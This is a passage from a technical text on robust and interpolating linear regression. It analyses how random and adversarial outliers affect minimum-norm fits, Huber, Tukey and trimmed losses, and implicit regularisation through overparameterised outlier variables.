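The proof first bounds the length of θ̂ − θ*. The lost signal is no longer than θ*, and the fitted noise is no longer than ‖ξ‖ divided by the smallest singular value of X, which the weak directions keep well above zero. The proof then shows that if a coefficient vector makes large predictions on fresh inputs relative to its length, its average squared prediction on the training inputs is at least half that on fresh inputs. If θ̂ − θ* is such a vector, the identity above limits the excess risk to 2‖ξ‖²/n. Otherwise, the bound on its length is enough to limit the excess risk.

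Both steps depend only on the training inputs X. So if those inputs are typical, the bound holds for all error vectors at once, including one that an adversary chooses after seeing the data.

The noise energy is the larger term when the signal-to-noise ratio ‖θ*‖²/‖ξ‖² is below 1/T_cn. In the running example T_cn is about 100, so this happens when the signal variance is less than ten times the noise energy. Above that threshold, the bound is of order 0.1‖θ*‖². The corresponding term in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is 0.33‖θ*‖², and the true value is 0.008‖θ*‖².

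This bound guarantees stability, in that errors of moderate energy can do only moderate damage, but it does not establish benign overfitting because it does not shrink as n grows. For ordinary noise of variance 1 it stays at about C, even in the enlarged versions of the running example where the actual excess risk tends to zero. Part of the reason is that the bound holds with very high probability, so it has to allow for the exponentially small chance that ordinary noise lines up with the inputs as an adversary's errors would. Chinot and Lerasle point out that σ² is the best rate any method can achieve for normal noise at that level of confidence.

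For errors that are independent of the inputs, they also proved a lower bound. When the signal-to-noise ratio is low enough,

excess risk ≥ c₃ · ‖ξ‖²/max{n, k̄},

where k̄ is the number of directions it takes to cover all but a small fixed share of the weak variance. In the running example k̄ is close to 100,000, so the lower bound is a constant times 1% of the noise energy, which is consistent with dilution. It reaches the order of the noise energy only if k̄ is at most of order n, as when p is proportional to n. It also does so if about n directions hold nearly all the weak variance, however many more there are. The 2020 version of the corollary has the smaller of n and k̄ in the denominator, but its proof gives the larger. With the smaller, the corollary would rule out benign overfitting for every spectrum.

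### Other norms

Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, extended the argument to the exact fit that minimises any given norm. They need only a small-ball assumption on the inputs: for some positive u and δ, the prediction xᵀh of every coefficient vector h is at least u times its root mean square with probability at least δ. Normal inputs satisfy this with u = 1 and δ = 0.32, and some heavy-tailed inputs satisfy it too. The bound has three ingredients:

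- r, a local complexity, which grows with the ability of coefficient vectors of norm at most 1 to match random signs on the training inputs;
- ‖ν̂‖, the norm of the smallest exact fit to the errors alone;
- ζ, the slowest rate at which the norm rises as we move away from θ* in a direction that hardly changes the predictions.

With probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−δ²n/16),

√(excess risk) ≤ max{√8/(u√δ) · ‖ξ‖/√n, r·(2‖θ*‖ + ‖ν̂‖)}.

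If ζ is positive, r‖ν̂‖/ζ can replace the last term, and the bound no longer depends on the size of the signal. ζ is positive only if the norm has a sharp corner at θ*, as the ℓ1 norm does at a sparse vector. The Euclidean norm has no such corners, so the bound still depends on the size of the signal, and the theorem reproduces the result of Chinot and Lerasle.

Adding weak features raises r but lowers ‖ν̂‖. In all the main examples of Chinot and colleagues, r‖ν̂‖ is of the order of ‖ξ‖/√n, so the whole bound is again of the order of the noise energy. The explicit constants are only partly useful. For normal inputs, the first term in the maximum is about 25 times the noise energy, but the other term is about 30,000 in the running example with unit signal and noise.

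Basis pursuit chooses the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Suppose the inputs are normal with equal variances and p exceeds n by slightly more than a logarithmic factor. If the number s of nonzero coefficients satisfies s·log(p/n) ≤ c₄n for a small constant c₄, the excess risk of basis pursuit is at most a constant times ‖ξ‖²/n. If the signal is not this sparse, the bound has an additional term, ‖θ*‖₁²·log(p/n)/n. Similar results hold for signals confined to a few groups of features, and for low-rank matrices when the fit minimises the sum of the singular values.

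The distribution of the inputs matters here too. For inputs with independent entries and about log p finite moments, Chinot and colleagues replace ‖ξ‖ by

‖ξ‖ + √(log(p/n)) · maxᵢ |ξᵢ|.

If the only error is one outlier and p/n = 1,000, this makes the bound 13 times larger. The extra term is unavoidable in general for ±1 inputs.

### Why no estimator can do better

Suppose an adversary may add any errors with energy about E. Take a coefficient vector h whose predictions have variance E. If the true vector is h, the adversary adds −Xh to the responses, and if it is −h, the adversary adds Xh. The data are the same in both cases, with every response equal to 0, so an estimator returns the same answer. Its excess risk is therefore at least E in at least one of the cases.

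Chinot and colleagues prove a more general lower bound: with probability at least 3/8, the excess risk is at least a fixed fraction of E. Neither a larger sample nor knowing that the signal is sparse or has low rank lowers this bound. Basis pursuit is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible method for sparse signals when the errors are limited only by their energy. The minimum Euclidean norm fit is too, provided that the noise energy outweighs the lost signal.

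A penalised method such as the lasso can match these guarantees if its penalty is small enough. An exact fit has no penalty to tune, but on ordinary independent noise it is much less accurate than the tuned lasso, which can use a larger penalty to average out the noise.

This argument concerns an adversary who changes every response by a small amount, not one who can change only a few responses but by any amount.

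### An adversary in the running example

Suppose the signal and the ordinary noise have variance 1, and the first strong feature has a true coefficient of zero. The adversary picks the 50 examples whose first feature is largest in absolute value, roughly those beyond ±1.96. It adds 10 to the response when the feature is positive and subtracts 10 when it is negative.

Averaged over the 1,000 examples, the product of the first feature and the shift is about 1.17. The fitted coefficient on this irrelevant feature is therefore 1,170/1,100 ≈ 1.06, which adds about 1.1 to the excess risk. Noise in the other coefficients adds another 0.07. The excess risk rises from 0.027 to about 1.2, which is worse than always predicting zero.

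Random errors mostly cancel when the fit combines them, so the damage grows in proportion to their number. An adversary who sees the data can align the errors so that they add up, and the damage then grows roughly with the square of their number. With only one error, the adversary gains little by choosing where to put it. Shifting a randomly chosen response by 1,000 adds 18 to the excess risk, and shifting the most damaging one by the same amount adds about 35.

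The next table gives the added excess risk for shifts of 10, in the running example and in its enlarged version with n = 10,000.

| Share corrupted | Random, n = 1,000 | Adversarial, n = 1,000 | Random, n = 10,000 | Adversarial, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 3.6 | 0.02 | 4.2 |

More data removes the effect of the random outliers but not of the adversarial ones. With 5% of the data corrupted, the implicit penalty that shrinks the false coefficient vanishes as n grows, so the coefficient tends to 1.17 and the added excess risk to about 1.4.

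These outliers have an energy of 5, so the damage is well below the limit set by the theorem. An adversary who could alter every response would do more damage with the same energy. For example, adding 2.24 times the first feature to each response raises the excess risk by about 4.1.

Early stopping gives little protection, because gradient descent fits the strong directions first and the false signal lies in one of them. Stopping at total step length 0.003 lowered the excess risk from 0.12 to 0.07 when the outliers were random, but with this adversary it lowers the risk only from 1.23 to 1.11. Even at the best stopping time, about 0.00055, the excess risk is 0.59, and gradient descent has fitted less than half of the strong part. Validation data with the same corruption would not reveal the problem, because the false coefficient also helps to predict the corrupted validation responses.

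The amount of data per parameter also affects how fast the damage grows with the corrupted share ε. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied a regression in which each example has only one nonzero feature. A cap B limits the influence of any one example, and the attacker shifts each poisoned response by an amount proportional to B, always in the same direction relative to its feature. With many examples per coefficient, every coefficient moves by about εB, so the excess risk is of order (εB)². With p/n fixed, most coefficients have no poisoned examples, but each of the others moves by about B. The average damage is then of order εB², proportional to the noise energy.

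A low cap also discards signal from rare large clean examples. If those examples have a power-law tail with exponent q and a share ε of the data is poisoned, the best cap gives an excess risk of order ε^(2−2/q) with ample data and ε^(q/(q+2)) with p/n fixed. At q = 4, halving ε cuts the excess risk by about 65% with ample data but only about 37% with p/n fixed.

### What one bad example can do

An adversary who can also alter inputs needs only one example. Suppose that the first feature has a nonzero true coefficient, and the adversary replaces one example with a row whose first feature is L and whose response is 0. The feature's sum of squares rises by L², so the fit keeps a share

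n/(n + L² + 100)

of the coefficient. At L = 100 this is about 9%, as with the random input error of the same size.

If the response is cL instead of 0, the coefficient moves towards c. For a feature whose true coefficient is zero, it is within about 0.1% of c at L = 1,000, so one example can set it to almost any value. The bounds above do not cover this attack because they assume that all inputs come from the same distribution.

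With clean inputs, one response is still enough to break any interpolator. Every exact fit satisfies xᵢᵀθ̂ = yᵢ, and therefore

‖θ̂‖ ≥ |yᵢ|/‖xᵢ‖.

As one response grows without limit, the coefficient vector must too. Every method that fits the data exactly therefore has a breakdown point of 1/n, whatever its norm, loss or training algorithm. This is compatible with the stability bounds, because an error of size L in one response has energy L²/n, which also grows without limit.

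Penalising large coefficients does not by itself protect a regression from an adversary. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013) proved in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* that the lasso, which has such a penalty and does not interpolate, also has a breakdown point of 1/n.

### What robust regression guarantees when n is well above p

Ordinary least squares is just as fragile when there are more examples than parameters. Hoang (2024) shows in *The poison of dimensionality* that one added example can make any chosen coefficient vector the least-squares solution. The attacker computes the gradient of the clean loss at that vector and adds an example whose gradient cancels it.

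Other estimators limit the damage however large the outliers are. The usual model, strong contamination, lets an adversary inspect the data and then replace up to a share ε of the examples, including their inputs. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, compare the guarantees for normally distributed inputs with an unknown covariance matrix and noise of variance σ². In the table below, κ is the ratio of the largest input variance to the smallest. The last two columns give the number of examples needed when ε = 5%, with constants and logarithmic factors set to 1.

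| Computing time | Excess risk, up to constants | Examples needed | For p = 10 | For p = 100,010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | σ²ε² | p/ε² | 4,000 | 40 million |
| Polynomial | σ²ε²·log²(1/ε) | p²/ε² | 40,000 | 4 trillion |
| Nearly linear in the data | σ²εκ | p/ε⁴ | 1.6 million | 16 billion |

The last row is a new algorithm by Adil and colleagues, and it works only if εκ is below some constant.

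If an adversary controls a share ε of the examples, more data cannot reduce the excess risk below order σ²ε². Two linear models with slightly different coefficients produce nearly the same distribution of data, so the adversary can make them indistinguishable. For normal inputs and noise, the adversary can do this even when the difference between the models' predictions has a standard deviation of about πεσ. At ε = 5%, no estimator can therefore guarantee an excess risk below about 0.007σ².

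Random outliers impose no such limit. D'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020) proved in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* that the error can vanish even if random outliers corrupt all but a small share α of the responses, provided that n grows faster than p/α².

### Why these guarantees fail when p exceeds n

The guarantees in the table do not depend on the size of the signal. When p > n, no estimator can have such a guarantee, even with clean data, because coefficient vectors that produce identical training responses can differ by any amount in their predictions for new inputs.

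Robust methods also rely on the clean examples to identify the corrupted ones. When n is well above p, a fit to the clean examples leaves large residuals on the outliers. But if p > n and the inputs are linearly independent, a linear model can fit any responses exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the responses are clean.

Even the least demanding methods that Adil and colleagues list need about p/ε examples, which is two million for the running example. The variances in that example also differ by a factor of 1,000, so εκ is 50 at ε = 5%, far outside the range of the nearly linear-time methods. Adil and colleagues give evidence that the restriction on εκ is partly inherent. When εκ is large, efficient algorithms may need about min{pε²κ², ε²p²} examples to do much better than predicting zero. That is 25 million examples for the dimensions of the running example. This evidence concerns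 the hardest covariance matrices, though, and in the running example someone who knew which ten features were strong could drop the others and use the p = 10 column.

High dimension can defeat simpler defences even when n is much larger than p. One such defence runs gradient descent but replaces the average of the examples' gradients with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Hoang considers an attacker who chooses a vector α and adds ordinary-looking inputs x with responses αᵀx. The gradients of these added examples are all zero at θ = α. The honest examples' gradients there point in nearly random directions and almost cancel, so the geometric median is also zero and training stops if it reaches α.

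The theorem requires uncorrupted inputs with no preferred direction. With 5% of the data poisoned, it also requires about 61,000 features and more than four billion uncorrupted examples. According to *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018), a different efficient method achieves an excess risk of order σ²ε²·log²(1/ε) from about p/ε² examples when the inputs are normally distributed with no preferred direction. The weakness is therefore in the geometric-median defence, since the problem can be solved.

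Structure in the signal can make up for a shortage of examples. If only s coefficients are nonzero and the adversary corrupts m responses, the rates in *Robust estimation with Lasso when outputs are adversarially contaminated* (2020) give a root excess risk of order

√(s·log p/n) + (m/n)·√(log n · log(n/m))

for noise of variance 1. With 1,000 examples, a million features, one nonzero coefficient and 50 corrupted responses, this corresponds to an excess risk of about 0.12 if the constants are 1. The outliers can be of any size. The bound for basis pursuit, by contrast, grows with the square of their size.

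Sparsity also helps when the adversary can corrupt inputs. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018) gave the first efficient sparse regression algorithm that withstands a constant share of arbitrary outliers in both inputs and responses. The number of examples it needs depends mainly on the sparsity and grows more slowly than p. In *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs*, Liu and Novikov (2024) reduced the root excess risk below order √ε with fewer than p² examples. No earlier polynomial-time method had done this for normal inputs with a general covariance matrix. None of these estimators interpolates, because an estimator must leave an arbitrarily large outlier unfitted to withstand it.

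## Do robust losses and trimming beat plain interpolation?

Robust losses and trimming can beat plain interpolation, but only if they avoid fitting the outliers. In the running example with 5% of responses shifted by 10 at random, plain interpolation has an excess risk of about 0.12. A robust loss with a small penalty can reduce this to about 0.03, but the same loss trained to zero training error gives 0.12 again.

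### Three ways to limit an outlier's pull

In gradient descent, each example moves the coefficients along its input vector, weighted by the slope of the loss at its residual r. For the squared loss r²/2, the slope is r, so a residual of 100 gets a hundred times the weight of a residual of 1.

The Huber loss caps the slope at a threshold δ:

H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ|r| − δ²/2 otherwise.

The Tukey loss is completely flat beyond a threshold k. *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (2026) defines it as

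ρ(r) = (k²/6)·[1 − (1 − r²/k²)³] if |r| ≤ k, and k²/6 otherwise.

The slope of the Tukey loss, r(1 − r²/k²)², rises and then falls back to zero at r = k, where it stays. For noise of standard deviation 1, the usual thresholds are δ = 1.345 for the Huber loss and k = 4.685 for the Tukey loss. With plenty of data and normal noise, these make both methods 95% as efficient as least squares. At a residual of 10, the slope is then 1.345 for the Huber loss and zero for the Tukey loss, so the residual affects only the Huber fit.

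Least trimmed squares keeps the squared loss but leaves out the worst-fitting examples, minimising the sum of the h smallest squared residuals for a chosen h. According to *Non-asymptotic analysis of the performance of the penalized least trimmed squares* (2025), its breakdown point can reach 50% in large samples, compared with 0% for both squared and absolute error.

When p exceeds h, a linear model can fit any h examples exactly, so the sum of squared residuals is zero for every subset and cannot be used to identify the clean examples. Alfons and colleagues therefore added an ℓ1 penalty. Their sparse version has a breakdown point of (n − h + 1)/n for any number of features, or about 25% if h is 750 out of 1,000. Penalised regression with the Huber loss or any other convex loss still has a breakdown point of 1/n. The Huber loss has a bounded slope, but each example's contribution to the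 gradient is that slope times its input vector, and an attacker who can alter inputs can make the vector arbitrarily long.

### Why the loss stops mattering at zero training error

If gradient descent starts from zero and all residuals vanish, it reaches the minimum-norm interpolator whatever the loss, as the loss-independence lemma showed. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved a similar result for methods that keep changing the examples' weights during training. If such a method drives the training error to zero, its limit depends only on the starting point and the data. With small enough steps, the error goes to zero whenever every weight settles at a positive value. Very wide neural networks behave nearly the same way. A ridge penalty changes the result substantially only if it is large enough to noticeably worsen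 the fit to the training data.

Statisticians often compute robust fits by iteratively reweighted least squares. This method gives each example the weight slope/residual, solves a weighted least-squares problem, and repeats. At an exact fit every residual is zero and every weight is 1, so the next solution is the same fit, as Werner points out. With the Huber loss, a different start does not help either. All its weights are positive, and the minimum-norm solution of a weighted problem with p > n is

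XᵀW^(1/2)(W^(1/2)XXᵀW^(1/2))⁻¹W^(1/2)y = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where W is the diagonal matrix of weights. The weights cancel, and the method arrives at the minimum-norm interpolator after one step.

Tukey weights can be exactly zero, which removes an example from the problem. Suppose reweighting starts from zero coefficients in the running example, with unit signal and noise. The clean responses have a standard deviation of 1.4, so only about one in a thousand lies beyond the cutoff of 4.685, while all the responses shifted by 10 do. The first step therefore drops the outliers and interpolates the rest, with an excess risk of about 0.028. The outliers' residuals stay near 10, so later steps do not bring them back. If the shift were 3, nearly 90% of the outliers would get a positive weight and be fitted exactly.

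Like the truncated squared loss, the Tukey loss is minimised by an exact fit, but training may not reach one because large residuals contribute nothing to the gradient.

### Early stopping and penalties

The Huber loss changes the path to the exact fit because it caps each outlier's pull, which is the derivative of the loss at its residual. In the running example, the weak features reduce an outlier's residual at about 100 times its pull. By a total step length of τ = 0.007, gradient descent on the Huber loss has fitted only about 0.9 units of each 10-unit shift, whereas the squared loss would have fitted about half of it. Stopping near that time gives an excess risk of roughly 0.025, compared with 0.065 for the best early stop with squared loss. If the shifts are 100, the Huber result hardly changes because the pull is already at its cap, but the best early stop with squared loss has an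 excess risk above 0.8.

An explicit penalty also keeps residuals away from zero, and here we can work out its effect. Add a ridge penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the sum of Huber losses. For given strong coefficients v, let eᵢ = yᵢ − sᵢᵀv be what the strong features leave unexplained. The weak features can fit a part u of eᵢ at a cost of μu²/200, and the rest incurs the Huber loss. Minimising over u gives a multiple of another Huber loss in eᵢ, with the larger threshold

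δ′ = δ(1 + 100/μ).

The strong coefficients then minimise the sum of these new Huber losses plus ((100 + μ)/2)‖v‖². As μ tends to zero with δ fixed, δ′ tends to infinity, and we recover ridge regression with squared loss and a penalty of 100. This penalty comes from the weak features, which also remove the robustness of the Huber loss.

With the usual δ = 1.345 and μ = 1, the new threshold is 136, so outliers of 10 still have their full effect on the fit and the excess risk stays near 0.12. Raising μ to 100 lowers the threshold to 2.7 and the excess risk to about 0.044, but the larger penalty also loses some signal. Keeping μ = 1 and reducing δ to 0.0133 works better, lowering the threshold to 1.345 and the excess risk to about 0.03. The size of the outliers then no longer matters, as long as they are well beyond the threshold. Against the adversary who shifts 50 responses by 10 to imitate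 a signal in the first feature, the same settings give an excess risk of about 0.08 instead of 1.2.

### Werner's simulations

Werner compared plain interpolation with robust methods in a simulation study published in May 2026. The main experiments used 50 training examples and between 5 and 5,000 normally distributed features, 20 of which affected the response. Their coefficients were either standard normal or uniform between 1 and 2. The features were either independent with variance 1 or positively correlated, and the signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0.1 to 5. Werner corrupted 10%, 25% or 50% of the training examples by adding 100 to either the response or a random tenth of the example's features. Werner repeated each setting 500 times and used clean test data.

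The study covered five methods:

- minimum-norm interpolation
- gradient descent on the Huber loss
- gradient descent on the Tukey loss
- sparse least trimmed squares with h = n/2
- a robust form of boosting, which adds up many simple predictors (only up to p = 1,250)

Werner also used each of the last two to select a supposedly clean subset and then computed the minimum-norm fit to that subset.

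With corrupted responses, the test error of plain interpolation rose until p reached n and then fell all the way to p = 5,000, where it was comparable to the error after training on clean data. Corrupted inputs hardly affected the test error. The Huber fits followed a similar curve, but their training error reached zero only at some p above n, sometimes as high as 1,250, and their test error began to fall again at about that p. They ended with a higher test error than plain interpolation. The Tukey fits never interpolated, and their test error was nearly flat at large p.

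Sparse least trimmed squares did about as well with 10% or 25% of responses corrupted as with clean data. With 50% corrupted, its test error was about 5,000 at every p. One explanation is that a linear model fits the shifted half just as well as the clean half, with an intercept 100 higher. Fitting the shifted half gives a squared error of about 10,000, so doing that half the time would give an average of about 5,000.

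Werner ran further experiments on plain interpolation and the Huber loss with 200 training examples, 10% to 90% of responses corrupted, and shifts of 100 or 10,000. The error curves for plain interpolation kept their shape, but the errors were much higher with the larger shift. With shifts of 10,000 and 10% or 25% corruption, the error of the Huber fits was lowest at p = 20 and never fell again. Werner concludes that plain interpolation is surprisingly robust and outperforms the robust methods when p is large.

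### Did interpolation learn anything?

Werner compares the methods with each other and with fits to clean data, but not with always predicting zero. That comparison matters because a minimum-norm fit with very many equal features has tiny coefficients. At n = 50 and p = 5,000 it keeps only n/p = 1% of the signal. With standard normal coefficients the signal variance is about 20, so the lost signal adds 19.8 to the excess risk. By the dilution formula for random outliers, the corrupted responses add ‖o‖²/(p − n − 1):

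| Responses corrupted | Lost signal | Fitted outliers | Total | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 0 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 10% (5 of 50) | 19.8 | 10.1 | 29.9 | 20 |
| 25% (12 of 50) | 19.8 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 20 |
| 50% (25 of 50) | 19.8 | 50.5 | 70.3 | 20 |

Ordinary noise adds between 0.04 and 2, depending on the signal-to-noise ratio. The fit to corrupted data is therefore worse than predicting zero. Adding features cannot change this, because an exact fit with equal features beats predicting zero only if the noise energy is below the signal variance, and here the noise energy is at least 1,000. The falling curve shows the coefficients shrinking towards zero, which reduces the outliers' influence.

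At p = 60 the same outliers would add more than 5,000 to the excess risk, so the difference between 30 and 20 is small by comparison. Both are far above the excess risk of about 3.3 that least squares would achieve with only the 20 relevant features and the 45 clean examples, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. For 200 examples, 4,000 features and 10% of responses shifted by 10,000, the formula gives an excess risk of about 530,000 for plain interpolation, compared with 20 for predicting zero.

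The result for corrupted inputs has a similar explanation. Adding 100 to a tenth of an example's inputs multiplies the squared length of its input vector by about 1,000, which nearly removes the example from the fit. Losing a tenth of the examples makes little difference to a fit that keeps only 1% of the signal.

Werner's correlated features offer a fairer test because they share one strong direction. If the coefficients are uniform between 1 and 2, most of the signal lies in that direction, and predicting zero has an excess risk of about 270. With 10% of responses corrupted, the exact fit at p = 5,000 should have an excess risk of about 75, so interpolation learns from corrupted data here. With standard normal coefficients, less of the signal lies in the strong direction, and the exact fit is again worse than predicting zero, with an excess risk of about 47 compared with 25.

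Giving the features a mean of 5 removed the benefit of large p, because such features act as an intercept and the fit adds the average error in the responses to every prediction. When 10% of responses are shifted upwards by 100, predictions are about 10 too high, which adds 100 to the excess risk at any large p.

The ranking of the methods is also doubtful. By the same formula, a minimum-norm fit to 25 clean examples has an excess risk of about 19.9, so trimming should beat plain interpolation whenever it removes all the outliers. The Huber fits would have matched plain interpolation at large p if they had started from zero and converged, so their higher error must come from the starting point or from stopping early. Werner does not state the starting point, which the user has to supply according to the software's manual, r-universe's *Maximum Tangent Likelihood Estimation for Robust Linear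 Regression and Variable Selection* (2024). Werner also limited every run to 100 iterations. The Huber fits reached this limit when p was near n, and also at large p when 25% or more of the examples had corrupted inputs.

The thresholds may also have disadvantaged the robust losses. Werner used δ = 1.345 and k = 4.685 throughout and mentions no rescaling, but the standard deviation of the noise was about 2 at the highest signal-to-noise ratio and 14 at the lowest. If the Tukey runs started from zero, about a third of the clean examples would have contributed nothing to the gradient at the first step at the highest ratio, and three quarters at the lowest.

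### What tuned robust losses achieve

*Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance* (Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues, 2023) provides a comparison with well-tuned methods. It derives exact error formulas for the squared, absolute and Huber losses, each with a ridge penalty, as n and p grow with n/p fixed. The inputs are normal with equal variances. A share ε of the responses are outliers, each equal to β times the clean response plus noise of a different variance.

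If β = 1, the outliers differ from clean examples only in their noise, as random outliers do. If β = 0, they replace the response with pure noise. The error then includes the negative of the clean response, so it depends on the inputs and does not average out with more data. With ε = 0.3, β = 0 and signal variance 1, unpenalised least squares converges to 70% of each true coefficient, which leaves an excess risk of 0.09. If the clean noise has variance 1 and the outlier noise has variance 5, minimising the absolute loss reduces this bias, but the estimate still converges to about 85% of each coefficient, with an excess risk of 0.023.

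For all three losses, the coefficient vector converges to the right direction, so only its length is wrong. When β is below 1, it is too short, and a ridge penalty can only make it shorter. Finding the right length requires clean validation data or prior knowledge. When β is above 1, the vector is too long and a tuned penalty corrects it.

If the test data contain the same outliers, the best length is itself shorter, and least squares finds it. The absolute loss, or a Huber loss with a fixed threshold, can then be the inconsistent one. For β between 0 and 1, this happens when

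(outlier noise variance) − (clean noise variance) < (1 − β)²(2ε − 1).

For example, consistency is lost when β = 0, ε = 0.6, the clean noise has variance 1 and the outliers have variance 0.5. Tuning the Huber threshold as well as the penalty restores consistency.

On such test data, the tuned Huber loss is often no better than squared loss. In one case with 10 examples per feature, noise of variance 1 on the clean examples and 30% outliers with β = 0, the best Huber threshold is infinite whenever the outliers' noise variance is below 1, so the two losses are identical. The Huber loss has a clear advantage only when the outliers are very noisy and neither rare nor dominant. If they are rare and extremely noisy, its advantage shrinks as n/p grows.

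When n and p are comparable, the Huber loss needs a tuned ridge penalty as well as a tuned threshold. Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, studied normal noise contaminated with heavy-tailed noise. With a small fixed ridge penalty λ, the Huber loss was clearly worse than the best possible estimator, even at the best threshold. When they tuned both λ and the threshold, it matched the best possible estimator or came very close, including for noise of infinite variance. They derived their formulas with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, and the formulas agreed with simulations at 1,000 features.

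With the small fixed penalty, the error had two local minima as a function of δ, one at an ordinary threshold and the other at a δ proportional to λ. A tiny δ turns the Huber loss into δ times the absolute loss, and dividing the objective by δ raises the effective penalty to λ/δ, so a tiny δ makes up for a penalty that is too small. As n/p increased, the best threshold jumped from the second minimum to the first. The running example showed a related effect, where μ = 1 worked well only with a δ of 0.0133.

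If the inputs are normally distributed and both parameters are tuned, the error falls in proportion to p/n when data are plentiful, even if the noise has infinite variance. Heavier-tailed noise only increases the constant of proportionality.

In an example with contaminated normal noise, the Tukey loss had a lower error on clean data than the Huber and squared losses, with the ridge penalty and any threshold tuned for each. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, where they proved exact formulas for non-convex losses under a stability condition. Their proof needs a loss that keeps growing, so they added a small cubic term beyond the Tukey threshold. They did not prove that the tuning step is valid.

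## Can implicit regularisation separate outliers from signal?

Gradient descent can separate large outliers from the signal if the model has an extra variable for each training example. The enlarged model still fits every response exactly, but the extra variables absorb most of each outlier, so θ fits little of it. In the running example with 5% of responses shifted by 10, this cuts the excess risk from about 0.12 to 0.03. The improvement requires the extra variables to learn several hundred times faster than θ.

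The enlarged model is

y = Xθ + s, with s = u∘u − v∘v.

The outliers s have the same parameterisation as the coefficients of a diagonal linear network. Every entry of u and v starts at the same small value c, so s starts at zero.

### What the joint fit minimises

Giving coefficients different learning rates changes which exact fit gradient descent reaches. *Robust Recovery via Implicit Bias of Discrepant Learning Rates for Double Over-parameterization* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) shows this for ordinary linear regression in an appendix. If coefficient j has its own learning rate αⱼ, gradient descent started from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest Σθⱼ²/αⱼ, so coefficients with higher learning rates are penalised less.

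Suppose s were an ordinary variable, without the squares, and had a learning rate α times that of θ. Training would then converge to the exact joint fit that minimises ‖θ‖² + ‖s‖²/α. Since s = y − Xθ in any exact fit, this is ridge regression with penalty α. It does not single out outliers, because s absorbs the same share of small and large residuals.

The squares change the penalty on s. Let ν(t) be the sum over time of the joint model's residuals, y − Xθ − s. With infinitesimal steps,

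θ = Xᵀν, u = c·exp(2αν), v = c·exp(−2αν),

and therefore s = 2c²·sinh(4αν). If c is small, sᵢ stays close to zero until |νᵢ| approaches

λ = log(1/c)/(2α),

and then it grows very quickly. When training ends, |νᵢ| is therefore about λ for examples with a sizeable sᵢ, and at most about λ for the rest. Together with θ = Xᵀν and the exact fit, these are the optimality conditions for

minimise ½‖θ‖² + λ‖s‖₁ subject to y = Xθ + s.

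Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, prove this in the limit where c tends to zero and α grows with λ held fixed, assuming the limits exist.

Substituting s = y − Xθ turns the objective into ½‖θ‖² + λΣ|yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ|, which is the absolute loss with a ridge penalty. If λ exceeds the absolute value of every entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, then s is zero and θ is again the minimum-norm interpolator.

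### Setting the learning rates in the running example

In the running example, fitting a part a of any residual with the weak features adds a²/200 to the objective, and fitting the rest with the outlier variable adds λ per unit. The sum is smallest when the weak features fit the residual up to 100λ and the outlier variable fits any excess. This minimum is a multiple of the Huber loss with threshold 100λ, so the strong coefficients solve a Huber regression with the usual implicit penalty of 100.

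For the standard threshold of 1.345, λ must be 0.01345, which requires α to be about 340 when c = 0.0001. A shift of 10 then activates its outlier variable at a total step length of about 0.0014, when θ has fitted about 1.3 of the 10. An ordinary error of 1 never activates its outlier variable, because the weak features fit the error before its accumulated residual exceeds 0.01.

The table shows the effect of other ratios, for unit signal and noise and 5% of responses shifted by 10 at random.

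| Learning-rate ratio α | Threshold 100λ | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| 340 | 1.35 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.6 |

The outlier variables absorb almost nothing when the learning rates are equal, but at a ratio of 10,000 they absorb most of the signal along with the outliers. Training error cannot be used to detect a badly chosen ratio, because the joint fit is exact at every ratio.

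At α = 340, the method tolerates many random outliers. Shifting half of the responses by 10 gives an excess risk of about 0.10, compared with 0.95 for plain interpolation. It is less effective against the adversary who shifts responses to imitate a signal in the first feature. The excess risk is about 0.08 when the adversary controls 5% of the responses and about 0.3 at 10%. Most of this error would remain even with more data.

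Very large outliers require small training steps. Near the end of training, sᵢ responds to its residual at a rate of 4α|sᵢ|, so an outlier of 1,000 requires steps more than a thousand times smaller than θ alone would need. When c is not infinitesimal, the cap on an outlier's influence also rises slightly with the outlier's size. At c = 0.0001, θ fits about 1.5 of a shift of 10 and 1.9 of a shift of 1,000.

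### Low-rank matrices with gross corruption

Chong You and colleagues developed a method for recovering a low-rank symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues from linear measurements, some of which are badly wrong. They write the unknown n × n matrix as UUᵀ, where U can have up to n columns, and the corruptions as g∘g − h∘h. Gradient descent on the squared error starts with U, g and h close to zero, and the step size for g and h is α times the step size for U.

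The limit should minimise

‖UUᵀ‖_* + λ‖s‖₁, with λ = 1/α,

among all exact fits, where the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values and favours low rank. Unlike in the regression model, λ does not depend on the size of the start. Both parts of the matrix model grow exponentially from the same small value, so the factor log(1/c) cancels, whereas in regression θ grows additively.

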